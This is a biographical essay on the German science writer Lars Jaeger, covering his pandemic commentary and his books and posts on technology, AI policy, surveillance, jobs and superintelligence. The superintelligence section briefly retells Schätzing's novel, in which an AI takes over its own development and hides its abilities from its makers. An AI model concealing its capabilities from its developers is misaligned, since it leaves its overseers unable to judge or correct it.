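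Jaeger taught at the European Business School in the Rheingau around 2014 and at Zeppelin University in Friedrichshafen by 2020. What he taught there is unclear. He also gave talks, including two at the Deutsch-Amerikanisches Institut, a cultural center in Heidelberg. The first was part of a science festival in 2017. The second, *The great moments of science*, was a free online lecture on the ideas in *Sternstunden*, with questions by live chat.

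### Defending science in the pandemic

In the spring of 2020 Jaeger discussed the coronavirus in Naratek's interview *In the corona crisis, we believe in science*. Asked whether chaos theory, the subject of his doctoral thesis, could explain the situation, he said that the pandemic was growing exponentially, not chaotically, and that the mathematics was simple and old. If each infected person infects 2.5 others, for example, a single case leads to about 9,500 new ones in the tenth round.

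Jaeger compared the public's reaction to COVID-19 with how people responded to the plague. They too had been afraid and hoarded goods, and their rulers had closed borders. But they had gathered in crowds to pray, which spread the disease, whereas people now put their hopes in a vaccine. He noted that politicians who usually dismissed science, among them Donald Trump and Jair Bolsonaro, were now urging scientists to save them.

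He correctly predicted a vaccine within a year and further waves in the meantime. The European Union approved the first vaccine that December. He was less hopeful about public opinion and told Naratek that scientists had to present their findings more actively and stand up to ideological opponents.

On his blog in 2020, Jaeger discussed the rumor that 5G mobile networks had caused the COVID-19 pandemic. A later post was about scientists who opposed the coronavirus measures, and about where healthy skepticism turns into support for QAnon, an American conspiracy movement. In another, he considered how an open society should weigh freedom against solidarity.

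Opponents of the pandemic measures were awkward for Jaeger because they too claimed to doubt authority. Springer had advertised him in 2014 as a "Querdenker" (lateral thinker), and German protesters against the measures adopted that name in 2020. In an essay for the Swiss website finews criticizing the popular philosopher Richard David Precht, Jaeger himself wrote that most of what authorities had declared true in the past had proved false.

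Jaeger responded that scientific doubt follows a method, in which scientists keep testing their theories and correct mistakes as quickly as possible. In *The Stumbling Progress* he also endorsed the philosopher Karl Popper's rule that a theory is scientific only if some observation could refute it. The 5G rumor is refuted by the observation that the virus also spread in places without 5G. The rule helps less with questions such as how long schools should stay closed, because people who agree on the evidence can still weigh the harms differently.

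Jaeger's tone may have limited his influence on those who disagreed with him. In an interview with Naratek, he called the American president a lunatic and said that scientists were often neither skilled communicators nor good psychologists.

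## Books and articles on technology, artificial intelligence and society, 2017 to 2024

Besides his histories of science, Jaeger wrote five books about current technology and its consequences. He believed that technology brings both great benefits and great dangers, and that society has to steer it. Most of his writing on artificial intelligence (AI) is based on the same view.

In *Key technology Artificial Intelligence*, an undated blog post from between 2018 and 2022, Jaeger recalled that the railways came with exploding boilers and collapsing bridges, and that industrialization produced both growth and mass poverty. Quantum physics led to computers, lasers and modern medical diagnostics, but also to the atomic bomb. Jaeger disagreed with some skeptics' conclusion that people should stop developing technology, arguing that it had also reduced hunger, disease and the effects of extreme weather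 to a fraction of what earlier generations endured.

Jaeger thought that expectations of technology had changed more than its capacity for both good and harm. He wrote that Western authors were very optimistic about the future until the 19th century, and that utopias turned into dystopias only in the 20th. This account is too simple, since a plague wipes out humanity in Mary Shelley's 1826 novel *The Last Man*.

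### From changing nature to changing people

The first of the five books, *Supermacht Wissenschaft* ("Superpower Science"), came out in 2017, subtitled "Our future between heaven and hell". Its subjects include virus-sized robots, artificial life and algorithms that make life-and-death decisions. The publisher advertised it with a line from the engineering weekly *VDI Nachrichten*, whose reviewer found that Jaeger explained complex processes without preaching, but that the book was not light reading.

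Jaeger summarized his argument for ruprecht when he spoke at the Heidelberg science festival that year. He said that people had used technology to change nature for two or three hundred years and were now beginning to change themselves. He compared the present to the centuries from 800 to 200 BC, which the philosopher Karl Jaspers called the Axial Age and considered a turning point for all humanity.

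His main example was CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place. Earlier gene-editing methods were too laborious for most laboratories, and so imprecise that Jaeger compared them to a shotgun and CRISPR to a precision rifle. CRISPR was also cheap enough that he expected even school laboratories to use it. He was right, and companies now sell kits that classes use to edit harmless bacteria. In November 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of the first children with edited genes, which Jaeger also wrote about on his blog.

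In his 1961 play *The Physicists*, Friedrich Dürrenmatt asked whether people must do everything that is technically possible. Jaeger found Dürrenmatt's answer, that they will do it anyway, somewhat fatalistic. He counted about a dozen technologies that were now as consequential as atomic energy, and he doubted that politicians were ready for them. He told ruprecht that Angela Merkel, though a physicist, had accepted only after the Fukushima disaster that a nuclear plant becomes dangerous as soon as its cooling fails.

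### Quantum computers, the "Human Crisis" and the climate

*The Second Quantum Revolution* appeared in German and English in 2018. The first quantum revolution produced devices such as the transistor and the laser, which use quantum effects in huge numbers of particles. The second depends on controlling individual particles, and its best-known goal is the quantum computer.

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, whereas a quantum bit can be in a combination of both. A full description of n quantum bits takes 2ⁿ numbers, which is about a million billion for 50 quantum bits. But reading out the result gives only 50 ordinary bits, so a quantum computer is faster only at problems for which someone has found a way to make the wrong answers cancel out. Jaeger saw enormous possibilities for AI in quantum computers, though AI has so far advanced on ordinary chips.

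Jaeger reviewed Frank Schätzing's AI thriller *The Tyranny of the Butterfly*, which came out on 24 April 2018, according to DW's *Frank Schätzing creates an AI dystopia in latest thriller* (2018). Its hero, a deputy sheriff in California, walks through gates into parallel universes. In his review, also titled *The Tyranny of the Butterfly*, Jaeger explained where the idea of parallel universes comes from. Erwin Schrödinger imagined a cat in a closed box whose life depends on whether an atom decays. Quantum theory describes the unobserved atom as both decayed and intact, so the cat ought to be both dead and alive. In 1957 the physicist Hugh Everett proposed that both outcomes happen, each in its own world. Jaeger pointed out that these worlds then develop independently and cannot affect one another, so Everett's theory rules out the gates.

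*Mehr Zukunft wagen!* ("Dare More Future!") followed in 2019. The title echoes Willy Brandt's 1969 promise to "dare more democracy", and according to the subtitle, the book shows how everyone can benefit from progress. Jaeger thought the coming technological upheavals would lead to what he called "The Human Crisis". The phrase fits his earlier point that technology had begun to change people themselves.

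In *Ways Out of the Climate Catastrophe* (2021) he discussed energy policy and described what a climate-friendly economy could look like. The year before, he published an article in the *International Journal for Nuclear Power* on whether controlled nuclear fusion was getting closer. Fusion would avoid the danger he had criticized Merkel for overlooking, because a fusion reaction stops by itself when something goes wrong and leaves far less residual heat than a conventional reactor does.

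### Why he did not trust the market

Jaeger's fullest argument for public control is *Fantasies of technological omnipotence*, a post about Silicon Valley that probably dates from the summer or autumn of 2018. He used the investor Peter Thiel and the futurologist Ray Kurzweil as examples of people who were shaping the future without asking anyone. Both are transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome death and raise human abilities. Jaeger overstated Kurzweil's position when he described him as Google's technological chief strategist, since Google had hired him as a director of engineering.

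Could the free market control such people? Jaeger said no, and gave five reasons:

- **Cognitive biases.** Those who promote a technology have interests and ideologies that affect their judgment.
- **Information asymmetries.** By the 1980s most people knew that smoking was unhealthy, but hardly anyone can assess what AI or CRISPR will do. That makes it easy to manipulate the public.
- **Externalities.** Investors keep the profits while society bears the risks.
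- **Rent seeking.** Companies lobby against rules that would cost them money, such as those protecting privacy online.
- **Unequal ownership.** Internet markets tend to have one winner, which soon becomes a monopoly that is hard to break.

The third is the most important for a dangerous technology. Suppose a product earns its owner $100 million but has a 1% chance of doing $20 billion of damage to other people. The expected damage is $200 million, so society would be better off without the product, but an owner who never has to pay for the damage will sell it anyway.

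Jaeger accused Adam Smith's followers of overlooking these problems. The accusation may be fair when applied to Thiel's brand of libertarianism, but economists have studied most of these problems for decades. George Akerlof, Michael Spence and Joseph Stiglitz won the 2001 Nobel Prize in economics for work on information asymmetries.

### Germany, Europe and the race with China

In July 2018, the German government announced that it wanted "AI made in Germany" to become a globally recognized mark of quality (German Federal Government, 2018). Jaeger published a post on the government's hopes of global leadership soon afterwards, and a second comparing Germany with China around November. The cabinet adopted its full strategy on 15 November, according to de.digital's *Artificial intelligence strategy*.

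Around January 2019, Jaeger wrote about the proposals of the European Commission's expert group on AI as an example of how society might shape technological progress. The group had 52 members, according to one of them, Hasselbalch, in *EU High Level Expert Group on AI launches policy recommendations*. It published its final ethics guidelines and its policy recommendations later in 2019, so Jaeger must have been discussing the draft guidelines of December 2018.

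Jaeger thought Europe's chances in AI were poor. He believed the country with the most advanced AI would probably become the world's dominant economic and military power. In his view, only the United States and China were still competing, and China was about to take the lead. He attributed both countries' advantage to their data alone, not to better researchers or algorithms.

That explanation has not held up well. Developers have trained many of the leading language models largely on text from the public internet, which Europeans can collect too. Computing power has mattered at least as much as data, and for that reason the United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Jaeger's concern about Germany has held up better. *Eine Strategie für das KI-Zeitalter* (2025), an editorial in the economics journal *Wirtschaftsdienst*, describes the country as seemingly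 unprepared for AI.

### Manipulation, surveillance and jobs

In *Key technology*, Jaeger gave most space to what companies and governments were already doing with people's data, though he never explicitly ranked the dangers of AI. After a short passage on superhuman machines, he remarked that, for all the futuristic dreams or nightmares, AI was already causing dramatic social and political shifts.

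Jaeger expected AI to become better than people at recognizing emotions, and thought this ability would be standard within a few years. It could help carers and therapists, but a machine that recognizes emotions can also exploit them. Jaeger relied on others for evidence. He reported a claim by Tristan Harris, a former Google employee, that YouTube kept digital simulations of almost two billion users to work out which videos would hold their attention longest.

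He also described software from the German company Precire that produced a personality profile from a person's voice. The company had trained it on recordings and psychological profiles of about 5,000 people. Jaeger called the results very accurate, apparently because employers were already using the software to assess job applicants. Their use of it does not show that it works, and he cited no independent test. His warning that a totalitarian state could misuse such software holds even if the software is unreliable, because an inaccurate profile can also ruin someone's life.

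Jaeger gave more concrete examples of surveillance. Cameras and face recognition could already track individuals through a city in real time, and companies collected data through televisions and game consoles. In 2016 a customer had sued the maker of a networked vibrator for recording intimate details of its use. All this happened in democracies, and Jaeger pointed to China as an example of what happens when nobody can hold the government to account.

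He thought AI would also threaten the jobs of doctors, lawyers and teachers, and that up to 50% of today's professions would probably be superfluous in 25 years. In his view, inequality would then result from many people not being needed, and no longer from exploitation.

The 25 years run until the mid-2040s, so it is too early to judge this forecast. Jaeger gave no source for the figure, which resembles a well-known 2013 estimate by the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation. They estimated which jobs machines could technically take over, not how many would disappear. A profession can also survive while most of its tasks change.

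### Superintelligence

Jaeger believed that a superintelligence, an AI that exceeds the best human minds in almost every field, was coming. He wrote that AI would sooner or later surpass people in most and perhaps all cognitive areas, including intuition and creativity. Highly intelligent computers would speed up science, which would lead to even more intelligent computers, until people could no longer keep up.

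Whether this feedback gets out of hand depends on how quickly further improvements become harder to find. If the first new generation of AI takes two years to build and each later one takes half as long as the one before, any number of generations will fit into four years. If each instead takes 50% longer than the one before, the fifth alone will take about ten years. Jaeger assumed something like the first case without arguing for it.

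In Schätzing's novel, an AI takes over its own development and hides its abilities from its makers. In one scenario, AI combined with genetic engineering and other technologies brings about the end of humanity. Jaeger found the plot far-fetched, but he thought Schätzing had understood some real trends. Change was happening too fast for most people, several technologies were reinforcing one another, and even experts no longer fully understood the results. He grouped the novel with warnings from scientists and from entrepreneurs such as Elon Musk and Bill Gates. Jaeger also reported Schätzing's belief that a machine can be conscious, but did not give his own view.

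Neither the review nor *Key technology* explains why a superintelligence would harm people, or how its makers might keep control of it. Jaeger took the danger seriously, but his arguments about it are much less developed than his arguments about data and markets.

In 1993 the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within 30 years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Jaeger wrote that the world was well on track for 2023. In 2023 chatbots could write essays and computer programs, but no machine surpassed human intelligence overall.

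Jaeger did not mention that Vinge had also given a wider range, from 2005 to 2030. In July 2025 the *Wirtschaftsdienst* editorial reported that experts thought AI might match or surpass people in almost all cognitive areas within a few years. The 2023 date was therefore too early, but perhaps not by much. That judgement also depends on how general AI is defined. According to Soft Machines' *The enduring appeal of superintelligence, superabundance, and eternal life*, most people a decade ago would have expected a general AI to have goals and some kind of consciousness, whereas a definition now common in Silicon Valley is based on economic output.

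### Who should steer

Jaeger wanted the public to shape the future. He asked ruprecht's readers whether they wanted to leave it to a small elite in Silicon Valley or to a world public that values democratic debate. He said that people who run science on capitalist principles ask first what is feasible and profitable, when they should also ask what society considers acceptable.

His case against the market also counts against this remedy. If hardly anyone can assess what AI will do, most voters cannot either. Companies lobby governments because governments make the rules. Politicians have their own biases and interests, and Jaeger had little confidence in them.

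Jaeger told ruprecht that few passengers know in detail how a railway works, and that citizens need only the big picture of what a technology can do to their lives. That is enough for some decisions. People can object to employers reading their emotions without knowing how a neural network works, and in 2024 the European Union banned AI that infers emotions at work and in schools, except for medical and safety purposes. But technical details matter in deciding which tests a powerful AI system should pass before its release, so there the public has to rely on experts, many of whom work for the companies concerned.

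Competition between countries is another difficulty. The world public that Jaeger hoped for has no parliament, and a government that restrains its own companies may fall behind one that does not. Jaeger himself thought that the leader in AI would dominate the rest. He also wanted more privacy for Europeans while believing that they were losing because they lacked data, and *Key technology* does not resolve this conflict.

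### Last projects and death

Jaeger returned to the question of control in *Where Is Science Leading Us? And What Can We Do to Steer It?* (Springer, 2024). He wrote it with Michel Dacorogna, a physicist who had also worked at Olsen & Associates. The book reviews how science developed over the previous 60 years.

Two more books, one on nuclear fusion and one on AI, were due in 2024 or 2025. Searches have found neither, so they probably never appeared. *AI: A Broad and a Different Perspective*, a short Springer book from 2025, has eight authors, including Buscema and Lodwick but not Jaeger, so it is not the missing AI book.

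Jaeger died on 21 June 2024, aged 54. BAI's obituary, printed in its newsletter that autumn, is mostly about hedge funds and describes him as a welcome speaker at the association's events. Only one sentence covers his popular books, describing them as numerous, interesting and on very different subjects.
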